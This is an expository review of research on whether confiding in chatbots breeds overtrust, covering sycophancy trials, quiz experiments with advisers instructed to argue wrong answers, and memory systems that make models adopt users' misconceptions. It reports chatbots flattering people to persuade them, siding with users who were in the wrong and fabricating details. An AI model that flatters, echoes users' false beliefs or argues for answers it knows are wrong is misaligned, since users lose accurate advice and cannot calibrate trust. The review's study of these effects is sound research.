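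The subject also had little to do with anything they had confided. A person can come to trust a chatbot on how to apologize to a friend without trusting it on paperclips. Common sense is also enough to reject most of the bad suggestions, but the injured woman can't use it to tell whether a settlement is too low. A better test would have included some poor relationship advice in the conversations, although that would have been hard to do ethically.

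### Seeking advice and following it

In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophancy made people more inclined to take their problems to a chatbot. People generally preferred to seek advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the sycophantic chatbot than among those with the neutral one, a small effect (0.19 standard deviations). The effect appeared early and persisted without clearly growing, even though people felt more understood as the weeks went on. This is weak evidence against the idea that each further week of feeling understood brings more trust in advice.

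Ibrahim and colleagues then looked at what might explain the effect. In their statistical models, feeling understood accounted for 59% of it, finding the conversations helpful for 48% and being in a better mood for 34%, while increased certainty did not account for it. They conclude that sycophancy worked through the relationship and not through people's beliefs. The three explanations must overlap, because the percentages add up to 141%. People who feel understood probably also find the conversation helpful and leave it in a better mood. The researchers did not vary any of these separately.

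"Certainty" in this study also meant how sure people were of their own views, not how sure they were that the chatbot was right. Someone might come to see the chatbot as an excellent judge of careers without becoming more certain about leaving a job. So the lack of a link through certainty doesn't show that trust in advice stayed the same, and the link through helpfulness suggests that people may have valued the advice as well as the understanding.

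Their shorter studies give some evidence that people can like a chatbot's company without thinking its advice is the best available. After a single conversation, 391 people rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one on emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) but not significantly higher on practical information (0.07). In another study, 500 people tried the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

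Yet throughout the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on what it said. An analysis of the conversations found that its advice was more self-focused and less considerate of other people than the other versions' advice. Of these trials, this one comes closest to showing overtrust, because people were readier to follow advice that was arguably worse. But self-focused advice is sometimes right, for instance when someone is thinking of leaving a violent partner. Nobody checked which advice was mistaken or whether people followed it.

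People also don't always act on their intentions. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed up on what people did. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary of the trial, people who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. If people will follow advice after one conversation, they can start relying on a chatbot without first confiding in it for weeks.

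Luettgau and colleagues found no improvement in people's well-being, but we can't judge from this whether the advice was good. Seeing a dentist sooner or rejecting a low settlement could be the right decision and still not raise a person's score on a happiness scale a few weeks later. People may also say they followed advice when they only did what they had already planned to do.

Friends and relatives can catch poor advice, so it matters whether regular use of a chatbot makes people less likely to ask them. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people ended the week more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Those in the control and memory groups had also become less comfortable asking other people, while those in the questionnaire group were as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. People can feel comfortable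 asking for advice without believing it, and these participants had all just spent five days practising with a chatbot. Still, if the injured woman stopped wanting to ring a lawyer, she would lose a valuable check on her assistant.

### How close anyone has come to randomizing disclosure

To test whether confiding raises trust in advice, researchers would ideally assign some people to confide and others not to, then have everyone ask the same questions. Kirk and colleagues did part of this by assigning topics. People assigned to emotional topics had much more reason to reveal something personal than those assigned to politics. But the topic also changed the advice they received and whether they could use it, so confiding might have had nothing to do with the difference in reliance.

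Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, also assigned topics. Over four weeks, 981 people had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with a chatbot, by text or in one of two voices. The researchers detected no significant effects of these conditions on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. An earlier version of the paper reported some differences between the conditions, but the later analysis does not support them.

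People in that trial who trusted the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes. The researchers didn't assign levels of trust, so this correlation between people doesn't show which caused which. Trust might have led to dependence, but people who were already becoming dependent might also have needed to believe the chatbot was trustworthy. Without knowing how often the chatbot was right, we also can't say the people who trusted it most trusted it too much.

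Guingrich and Graziano asked their Replika users to avoid disclosing sensitive or identifying information. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the trial can't show much about what happens when people confide in a chatbot.

*I Hear You, I Feel You* (Lee, Yamashita and colleagues, 2020), a small trial, comes closest to randomizing disclosure itself. It randomly assigned 47 people to use a chatbot that disclosed a lot, a little or nothing about itself for three weeks. People told the more open chatbot more intimate things about themselves throughout the study. The random assignment therefore partly determined how deeply they confided.

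In principle, researchers could use this to test whether the people nudged into confiding came to trust the chatbot's advice more. But a chatbot's disclosures may also affect trust directly, as the experiments by Saffarizadeh and colleagues suggest, so any greater trust in the open chatbot might come from its disclosures rather than the users' own. A chatbot that asked some users more personal questions but revealed nothing about itself would avoid this problem.

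The table compares the trials of repeated conversation on the three things that a test of overtrust would need.

| Trial | Did the researchers randomize disclosure? | Did they measure trust in advice? | Did they know whether the advice was accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Only indirectly, through the topic | No, but they measured reliance and helpfulness | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | No, everyone discussed relationships | Partly, through rated competence and willingness to act | Only for the paperclip suggestions |
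| Ibrahim and colleagues | No, they varied agreement with the user | Partly, through advice-seeking and intentions to act | No, but they compared how self-focused it was |
| Fang and colleagues | Only indirectly, through the topic | Only trust in the chatbot generally | No |
| Guingrich and Graziano | No, they discouraged sensitive disclosure | No | No |
| Lee, Yamashita and colleagues | Nearly, through the chatbot's own disclosure | No | No |

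## Experiments on whether people learn how accurate a chatbot is

Misplaced trust would matter less if people soon found out how often their chatbot was right. The trials of repeated personal conversation can't show whether they do, because nobody knew which advice was good. Experiments with quiz questions avoid this problem, since researchers know the answers and can set how often the chatbot is right. In the most thorough of these experiments, people adjusted their reliance to the chatbot's accuracy only when they learned the correct answers afterwards.

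### The judge-adviser method

Psychologists developed the method to study advice between people. One person, the judge, answers a question alone and rates their confidence. Another person, the adviser, then recommends an answer, and the judge keeps or changes the original one and rates their confidence again. The researchers then either reveal the correct answer or withhold it.

The judge's first answer matters because the judge may already agree with the adviser before hearing the advice. If the judge switches to the adviser's answer afterward, the advice probably contributed to the change. Over several rounds, researchers can see whether judges switch more often for accurate advisers than for inaccurate ones.

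Some experiments with human advisers found that people could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. In a 2000 experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, people estimated the dates of historical events after hearing an adviser's estimate. Someone who roughly knows the date of the US constitution will be suspicious of an adviser who suggests 1450. A chatbot's wrong answer may be harder to catch if it comes with a fluent explanation.

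### Advisers that were always, sometimes or never right

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used this method with chatbots in four experiments. They wrote 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). In the first two experiments, participants got 49% right on their own, about the same as guessing.

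Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant's own answer in two of the four, so it was equally agreeable in every group. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant adopted its answer.

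The exposure was very short. Conversations in the first experiment averaged 1.2 minutes, so participants spent about six minutes with the adviser in total.

| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation? | Participant's view before the last conversation | Adopted the answer of an always-right adviser | Half-right adviser | Never-right adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
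| 2 (128 students) | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Yes | Confident and correct | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | Confident and correct | 38% | – | 48% |

The labels "always right" and "never right" describe only the first four conversations. The third experiment gives the best comparison because it randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. With feedback, participants followed the adviser with the good record far more often than the one with the bad record. Without feedback, they followed the adviser that had been wrong every time slightly more often, although the ten-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

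In the last conversation of the third experiment, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer to a question the participant had got right. So 67% of the people who had learned to trust a good adviser let it talk them out of a correct answer.

That may still have been sensible, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Suppose someone's confident answers are right 55% of the time and, after seeing an adviser answer four out of four questions correctly, they estimate that it is right five times in six. If the person's errors and the adviser's are unrelated, the adviser will be right in about 80% of their disagreements. Even well-calibrated trust will sometimes lead people to give up a correct answer.

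The 61% switching rate in the first experiment is harder to defend. Those participants had watched the adviser get all four questions wrong, and with only two options, the best response to an adviser that is always wrong is to choose the other answer. They were unsure of their own answers, so the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. But they also knew the adviser was poor. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, which suggests that their trust had fallen further than their reliance on it.

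People without feedback could also tell good advice from bad to some extent. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet people who had resisted a series of wrong answers were no warier of the adviser by the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The injured woman might likewise reject a poor suggestion about her sister and still trust the assistant just as much about the settlement.

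A user's own knowledge will help her least when she most needs advice. Across the four experiments, an AI adviser arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points with participants who began 90% confident, but only about one point with those who began 50% confident.

### Reliance that starts high

People relied heavily on the adviser from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be cautious at first and to rely on it more as it proved itself. In the first experiment, where people got feedback, the always-right adviser's success rate in disagreements rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth. The half-right adviser's fell from 77% to 54%, and the never-right adviser's from 56% to 35%. In the second experiment, where people got no feedback, success rates did not change systematically. Jones and colleagues conclude that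 trust in chatbots starts high and that people lose it, rather than gain it, through experience.

This is a little too strong. In the third experiment, 67% of people followed the adviser with the good record when they got feedback, compared with 38% without it, so feedback seems to have increased trust as well as reduced it. But if most people already follow a chatbot's advice at first, their reliance can't grow much.

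High initial reliance isn't necessarily overtrust either. Someone who scores 49% alone will do better by following any adviser that is right more often than that, and people had good reason to expect a chatbot to be more accurate than they were. Their mistake was to keep following it when it was always wrong.

These results challenge the idea that the injured woman starts out wary and comes to overtrust her assistant by confiding in it. If she would have followed its advice on the first evening, a month of confiding can't increase her reliance much. But it might sustain overtrust she already had, by making her more forgiving of mistakes or less inclined to ask anyone else. Her trust would then stay the same when it should have fallen, and researchers who looked only for rising trust would miss the problem.

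But people may start out more cautious with questions about their own lives than with a question about a rock in a canoe. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and most were undergraduates. Someone deciding whether to sign away a legal claim has much more to lose, so she might trust the chatbot less at first, leaving more room for her trust to grow.

The third experiment also suggests that people can learn whom to trust without any relationship. Half of its participants had no conversations and saw only a one-line hint from an AI assistant. They followed the hint 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversations. With feedback, though, they were still more likely to follow an accurate assistant. 25% followed the hint from an assistant that was always right, and 6% followed the hint from one that was never right. They may simply have learned that the hint was a useful clue.

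### Human advisers and flattery

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a chatbot with other participants acting as advisers. All 263 people making decisions got feedback. They ended up agreeing with the chatbot in 83% of conversations and with the human advisers in 65%. A good record also increased agreement more for the chatbot. In the last conversation, 90% followed the chatbot if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For the human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference.

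This doesn't mean that people would trust a chatbot over a lawyer, because the human advisers had no special knowledge and had to argue against their own original answer about half the time. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the chatbot. One claimed that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Participants may have learned from feedback that these advisers were right, but still thought they were ignorant because of their explanations.

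Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading people. Across the experiments, when the chatbot flattered someone in its first message, the odds that they would adopt its answer were about 2.5 times as high. For example, if 50% of people adopted the answer without flattery, about 71% would adopt it with flattery. The analysis controlled for several features of the participant's opening message, including whether it expressed disagreement. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the chatbot may have flattered people who already seemed easy to persuade.

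In about 8% of conversations, the chatbot also asked about the participant's life or engaged with them personally in some other way, which is the kind of contact that worries people about companion chatbots. It seemed more persuasive in these conversations, but the association was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tactics tested. Such brief exchanges are also weak evidence about the effects of confiding in a chatbot for a month.

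### When personal advice gets no feedback

None of these experiments involved disclosure, so their relevance to confiding is an inference. Participants needed prompt, clear feedback to learn how accurate the chatbot was, and personal advice rarely gets it. The injured woman can tell within days whether an exercise hurts her back, but if she confronts her husband on the assistant's advice and they separate, she won't know whether the advice was bad or the marriage was already over.

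A user may spend weeks with an assistant without getting enough feedback to correct her trust in it. Suppose she asks for advice 30 times in a month and learns how three pieces of it turned out. If the assistant is right half the time, there is a one in eight chance that all three were good, which would give her no reason to doubt it. If all three were about back exercises, she would also learn very little from them about its knowledge of insurance law.

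Without feedback on whether a chatbot's answers are right, a user may judge it by whether it agrees with her. Pescetelli and Yeung found in 2021 that people trusted human advisers more when those advisers confidently agreed with them. Agreement can be a useful guide to accuracy if the user is usually right, because an accurate adviser will then agree with her more often than an inaccurate one. It would be a poor guide with a sycophantic chatbot, which would repeat her opinions whether or not they were right.

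### Rapport combined with mistakes

To test whether confiding in an adviser stops people from learning how accurate it is, researchers would have to vary both disclosure and accuracy. A brief search found no experiment that did so. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) was the closest it found, but that study varied a chatbot's warmth rather than disclosure. The researchers gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. The warm version gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional words.

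When the chatbot was wrong, people's odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high for the warm version (p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance, but warmth raised the odds of agreeing with correct answers almost as much (1.9 times, p = 0.057). Warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree in general, without making them worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. That would still do harm on subjects where the chatbot is often wrong. The experiment lasted a single session, and people told the chatbot nothing about themselves.

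Participants could check the answers online, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the participants, 82 looked at a source other than AI for all six questions, and 63 never looked at one. Participants were no more likely to look when the chatbot was wrong. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, and their trust helped them when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

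*Personalized to Persuade* came a little closer to studying disclosure, because its chatbot could refer to the participant's work or hobbies. But the task, a decision about a fictional flood barrier, had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the references made people's trust less accurate.

*Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) tested whether a friendly relationship softens the effect of bad results. Over seven rounds, 132 Chinese students invested virtual coins in digital art with advice from a chatbot that a hidden person operated. The chatbot acted either as a friend or as a servant who called the student "master". Students entrusted the friend with 76 of their 100 coins in the first round and the servant with 66. Everyone lost money in the fourth and sixth rounds. After the first loss, trust ratings fell by 1.5 points out of 10 for the friend and 2.6 for the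 servant.

This looks like forgiveness that could preserve overtrust, but the evidence is mixed. After the first loss, investment did not fall significantly less in the friend group than in the servant group, and trust did not recover significantly faster. Without a neutral chatbot for comparison, the experiment can't rule out that the servant's manner put people off. Everyone saw the same results, so it also can't show whether friendship makes people worse at telling a good adviser from a bad one. The students with the friend may have reacted more sensibly, since one loss after three gains is not a strong reason to abandon an adviser.

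Trust also recovered quickly in this experiment. Across both groups, it fell from 8.2 to 6.2 after the first loss, then rose to 7.3 after the next gain. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) similarly suggests that reliance depends more on recent errors and the situation than on a stable attitude. If so, users may stay cautious for only a few days after a chatbot makes one memorable mistake.

Rapport might make mistakes more damaging. Two experiments from 2018 combined small talk with conversational errors, such as misunderstanding someone. *Getting to Know Each Other* (2018) used a robot that tried to persuade people to accept its rankings, and varied when the errors came. In *Culture, Errors, and Rapport-Building Dialogue in Social Agents* (2018), small talk seemed to worsen the effect of later errors on American participants, perhaps because the contrast was greater, but to soften it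 for Japanese participants. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant. Also, an agent that misunderstands a remark may still give good advice.

### What corrects trust

Discovering a false answer can lower people's trust in a chatbot, but often it doesn't. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% of chatbot users said that false answers had not changed their trust, 20% said their trust had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Some of those who reported no change may have ignored a warning sign, while others may already have been sceptical enough. About two-thirds recalled getting a false answer themselves, and most of them recognised it by its poor quality. More convincing false answers probably went unnoticed and so did not correct users' trust.

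The order of good and bad advice may matter too. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes a pilot study of a chatbot that advised people on computer security. One participant got two pieces of bad advice and stopped trusting it altogether. Another first got good advice about passwords and screen locks, then followed bad advice about antivirus software, saying they were not an expert. Some participants followed advice they doubted. These are only a few cases, but they fit the finding that people can rate a chatbot as unreliable and still do what it recommends.

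Knowing the subject can partly replace feedback. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gave correct and incorrect chatbot advice to community health workers, who could compare it with their own training. In clear-cut cases, the odds that they would trust correct advice were 3.9 times the odds for incorrect advice. When the chatbot presented its advice as the health department's, they followed 90.5% of the correct advice and 9.1% of the incorrect advice.

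Months of practice don't necessarily close the gap between confidence and accuracy. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%. On the hardest of four mathematics problems, 48% of participants got the right answer, but the share who believed they had was 35 percentage points higher.

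This is one of the few studies to combine months of chatbot use with answers the researchers could mark. However, they asked only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem whether they thought the solution was correct, while they marked the answers respondents submitted, so the gap may compare one group's beliefs with another group's accuracy. People also joined and left between surveys, and the study had no comparison group. With so few participants, two more correct answers in the last survey would have raised its score by about nine points.

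Another approach is to build a chatbot that refuses to give advice. In *Trust by Design*, Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026) developed one that helps students reflect on their emotions and relationships by asking one question at a time, based on what the student has written. They argue that this design calibrates trust by limiting the chatbot's authority.

Hassan and colleagues tested the system for about 15 minutes on four students. The three who had the dialogue gave the system an average user-experience score of 1.5, and the one who did not gave it 0. The researchers did not measure reliance or accuracy, so the pilot shows only that the three students with the dialogue liked the system more than the one without it.

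Some of their interview evidence even points the other way. One student said it was like talking with "someone real". Hassan and colleagues take this as a sign that users recognised the system's limits, but it could equally be a sign that users forgot them. The students also felt less afraid of judgement, which might encourage them to confide more. That would do little harm with a chatbot that never gave advice, but the same person could carry the habit over to an assistant that does. A chatbot that never gave advice would also be no use to someone who must soon decide whether to accept a settlement.

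## Tests of whether disclosure changes the assistant's reliability

The quiz experiments fixed how often the adviser was right, so only people's trust could change. A real assistant's reliability can change too. A user who confides in it for a month supplies details that may improve its advice, along with opinions it may start repeating back. Researchers have tested this mostly by giving chatbots invented or recorded personal histories and scoring the replies. Personal details helped when the right answer depended on them, but a stored opinion could turn a correct answer into a wrong one, especially on moral questions.

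### How personal details can improve advice

Advice that is safe for most people can be dangerous for a few. "Pay off the credit card as fast as you can" is sensible for someone with savings, but it could leave someone else unable to pay the rent.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money. Another model, o3, rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale. It typically rated the answers 5 when it had no information about the person asking, but rated the same answers about 3 when told that the person was highly vulnerable, for instance poor, isolated and chronically ill.

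The researchers then added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. The safety score of the answers rose from about 3 to almost 4 for highly vulnerable users and changed little for other users. Even with these facts, the advice to highly vulnerable users was not as safe as it looked to a judge who knew nothing about them.

People also seem to know what to disclose. Kempermann and colleagues asked chatbot users which of 14 facts they would be likely to mention, and asked professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice. On health questions, the two groups' top-five lists shared 4.5 facts on average, whereas lists drawn at random would share about 1.8. However, users only reported what they would disclose, and no human experts checked o3's ratings.

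Real conversations suggest that a lot of advice depends on such facts. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined health conversations from four countries, first without and then with a profile of the user's lasting health information. With the profile, about a quarter of the conversations that had looked low-risk turned out to be high-risk for that user, while only 5.6 to 9.9% of those that had looked high-risk turned out to be low-risk. This measures how much risk an outsider misses without the profile, not whether ChatGPT would have given better advice with it.

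Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, tested that more directly. They wrote 10 fictional people and 30 requests for advice on topics such as parenting, debt and training for a marathon. Five models answered with and without a memory of the person. The models were Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 from 2024, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B from 2025, and Gemma-4 31B from 2026. GPT-5.2 scored the replies.

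With the memory, all five models gave less harmful advice, and their advice scored 0.2 to 0.75 points higher for usefulness on a five-point scale. The share of harmful replies fell from 17% to 9% for Gemma-4, but only from 14.3% to 11.7% for Qwen3. The share of sycophantic replies, defined as those that supported the user's plan without raising critical missing information, also fell in every model, from 7–20% to 1–7%.

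But the memory also led the models to make things up. Between 3.7 and 11.7% of replies contained fabricated information, compared with at most 1% without the memory, apparently because a model that had some facts about a person was more likely to guess the rest. All five models also pointed out fewer facts that they still needed. This is partly expected, since a model that already has a person's heart condition in memory has one less thing to ask about. However, the models could have asked for more. When Litvak and Liu added a list of the kinds of fact that might be missing, such as deadlines, dependants and past attempts, the number of missing facts Llama pointed out per reply rose from 1.09 to 2.89 with the same memory.

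In one test, a 67-year-old man in remission from cancer asked for a letter telling his doctor that he would refuse vaccines. Given only the memory, Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned his cancer but wrote the letter anyway. Given the list as well, it did not write the letter and asked whether he had spoken to his oncologist.

The injured woman's assistant might likewise mention her debts, her job and her back in every reply and still never ask about headaches.

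### The same message after different histories

An assistant's reply should change when the user reveals something new. It is less obvious whether its reply to an ordinary message should depend on what the user revealed twenty minutes earlier. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether it does, in which simulated users reach the same message through different histories.

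A language model played 42 fictional users, one for each combination of six topics, such as family or career, and seven emotional vulnerabilities, such as a fear of abandonment. The researchers set the intimacy of each message at one of four levels: public facts, preferences, personal meaning, and emotional vulnerability. They compared histories that rose gradually to level 4 with histories that stayed there throughout, and histories that came down to level 1 with histories that never left it. After each history, the user sent the same next message, in four versions of increasing intimacy.

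The researchers scored replies from Phi-4 (2024), Qwen3-32B (2025), Gemma-3 27B (2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) on 26 behaviours. They tested each model with two pairs of histories and four versions of the message, which made 832 comparisons in total. The history made a significant difference in 119 of them (14.3%). The researchers corrected for running so many tests, so only about six of the 119 (5%) should be false alarms.

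The model's acceptance of the user's framing (the assumptions behind what the user said) changed most often, in 18 of 32 comparisons. Mentions of its professional limitations changed in 10. Both could matter for advice. For example, if the injured woman writes that the insurer's offer is obviously an insult, a good adviser might first ask how she knows.

Nobody scored these replies for accuracy, so it is unclear whether the changed ones were worse. For example, one user said they were concentrating on work and climbing. After the history that had built up gradually, Qwen3 called this "a really smart and protective way to manage your energy". After the history that had been intimate throughout, it suggested that the activities were a "shield" against the user's real feelings. Here, more disclosure led the model to challenge the user's account, which could be perceptive or could be an unwelcome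 misreading.

Kwok and colleagues then tested which feature of the history mattered. Changing only the most intimate level reached made a significant difference in 5 of 416 comparisons in one test and 8 of 416 in another. Changing only the order of disclosures did so in 5 of 416 and 1 of 416. Changing both the depth of disclosure and the number of turns spent at deeper levels did so in 85 of 416 (20.4%). They conclude that accumulated exposure to intimate disclosure matters more than the most intimate level reached or the order of disclosures.

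The "accumulated exposure" explanation seems right but is vague. Changing the average depth of disclosure while holding the peak and its position fixed made a difference in only 10 of 1,248 comparisons. The effect could come from depth and duration together, or from how recently the user said something intimate, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these possibilities.

Some effects outlasted the intimate part of the conversation. After users rose to level 4 and came back down, 38 combinations of model and behaviour showed a difference from conversations that had stayed shallow. After four more shallow turns, 30 of the 38 still did, though the median effect had shrunk to 58% of its original size. If it kept shrinking at that rate, about 11% would remain after sixteen shallow turns (0.58⁴).

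One user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks, then moved on to schedules and portfolio requirements. When the user later needed to find a marking guide, the model advised, "If searching starts another panic attack, stop, ground yourself". Someone who still has panic attacks might appreciate this advice more than someone who only wanted the document.

Each of these tests took place within a single conversation, so they don't show what happens over weeks. The effect might fade overnight, but if an assistant's memory carries the disclosure about panic attacks into every new conversation, the effect might not fade at all.

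Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, with people who had given emotional support in an existing set of conversations. All eight were more validating and more agreeable than the people. Three models differed from the human pattern of accepting or challenging framing as disclosure deepened, and all eight did as it became shallower. In one conversation, the human supporter reassured someone who was anxious about a test, then simply asked for the score when it came up. People aren't always right to drop the subject, so this difference doesn't measure accuracy either.

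### Two weeks of real conversation

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real conversation histories from 38 students at US colleges, who took their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics ranging from statistics homework to romantic films.

The researchers then gave these histories to five models from 2025, along with ten accounts of personal conflicts that ended in some version of "Was I wrong?" They had adapted the accounts from posts on a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered in three conditions, with no history, with the raw conversations, or with a memory profile summarizing what the conversations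 revealed about the student.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with raw conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

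Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in about 30% of cases without a memory profile and about 75% with one. In three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised, which suggests that the amount of personal information did not explain the effect. Unlike the conversations, the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which the models may have treated as a request to be nice.

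Two other results suggest that personal information may not explain all of the increase in sycophancy. Models that had inferred a student's personality more accurately were not significantly more sycophantic. When the researchers replaced the student's history with unrelated factual conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also tests whether the personal content matters, by giving a model no profile, the user's own profile or that of a very different person.

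The test could detect harm more easily than benefit. A student's questions about homework can't help a model decide whether the student was rude to a roommate, so the history had little chance of improving the answer. The user was also wrong in every account. A model that became more lenient with everybody would have scored worse here but better on accounts in which the user was right. The results therefore show increased agreement with the user, as with the warm chatbot in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, but not necessarily a poorer ability to tell right from wrong.

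This helps to explain why memory reduced sycophancy in Litvak and Liu's test and increased it in this one. Their fictional memories contained facts that gave a model reasons to object, such as the man's cancer, while the students' memories mostly didn't. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found similarly mixed effects, depending on the task. Personal information made models more emotionally supportive in every setting. It also made them more independent of the user's assumptions when they gave open-ended advice and less independent in debates, but made no difference in moral judgements.

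What an assistant remembers about an injured woman could make its advice about a settlement more or less reliable. If she has told it that her back still hurts every morning, it has a reason to advise against settling now. But if she has told it only that she is tired of the whole business and wants the money, it may just give her reasons to sign.

### When a memory keeps a mistaken belief

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested how a user's false beliefs affect a model's later answers. The researchers generated short conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception about science, medicine or a moral question. The model later answered a question on that point, given either the whole conversation or notes from one of three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. The researchers counted how often adding this history changed a correct answer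 to the one the misconception favoured.

The tests, run in March 2026, covered five models, including GPT-5.2 from late 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from early 2026. On science and medicine, GPT-5.2 switched in 1.1% of cases when it saw the whole conversation and in 2.6 to 3.7% when it saw the notes. On moral questions, where the source data had a strong consensus about the right answer, it switched in 5.7% of cases with the conversation and 41.2% with notes from Mem0. Sonnet 4.6 switched in 1.6% of cases with the conversation and 40.2% with the notes on the same moral questions.

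The notes did more harm than the conversation because they left out what the assistant had said. When a user says something false and the assistant corrects it, the conversation contains both statements, but a system that records only facts about the user keeps only the false one. With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the original assistant had supported the user's mistaken moral view or criticised it (43.7% and 42.1%). If the user accepted the criticism, the figure fell to 6.9%. Summaries about as short as the notes led to much less switching, so length was not the main problem.

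Notes from the memory systems also moved the model to the correct answer in some cases where the user had been right and the model wrong. This happened in 38 to 43% of such cases on science and medicine and 72 to 87% on moral questions. Whether such a memory helps therefore depends on how often the user is right.

GPT-5.2 got 94.8% of the moral questions right with no history. If Mem0's rates apply to it, a user who was always wrong would lower its accuracy by about 41 points (0.437 × 94.8), while one who was always right would raise it by only about 4.5 (0.867 × 5.2), because it had few errors left to correct. By this rough calculation, the user would need to be right about nine times in ten for the memory to do more good than harm. On science and medicine, where the possible loss was far smaller, being right a little under half the time would be enough.

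Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies with Mem0. A warning that the notes might contain misconceptions reduced switching on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%, but slightly worsened the model's recall of ordinary facts. Including the assistant's side of the conversation in the notes reduced switching to 20.3%, and replacing the notes with a summary of the conversation reduced it to 12.8%. Both of these changes slightly improved recall.

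Neither including the assistant's side of the conversation nor using summaries fully solves the problem. When the assistant's side was included, Mem0 often recorded the correction as the user's belief, so the user appeared to hold two contradictory views. The summaries had no update mechanism, and after months they could contain many claims that were no longer true. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) recommends testing filters on what an assistant writes to its memory, while checking how much of the benefit of personalization remains.

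The test is also harsher than ordinary use, because every later question concerned a misconception already in the notes. That may be why GPT-5.2 did so badly here even though GPT-5.1, its close predecessor, had shown no significant change with the students' profiles. But people do return to the same subject. The injured woman might mention her husband's selfishness in the first week and ask in the fourth whether she should leave him.

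### Warmth, sadness and accuracy

Confiding doesn't retrain an assistant, but companies do train assistants to be warm, and people may confide more readily in warm ones. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether such training reduces reliability. They took 1,617 real conversations, had a model make the chatbot's replies warmer while keeping their content, and trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten conversations, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The figures below come from the version published in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

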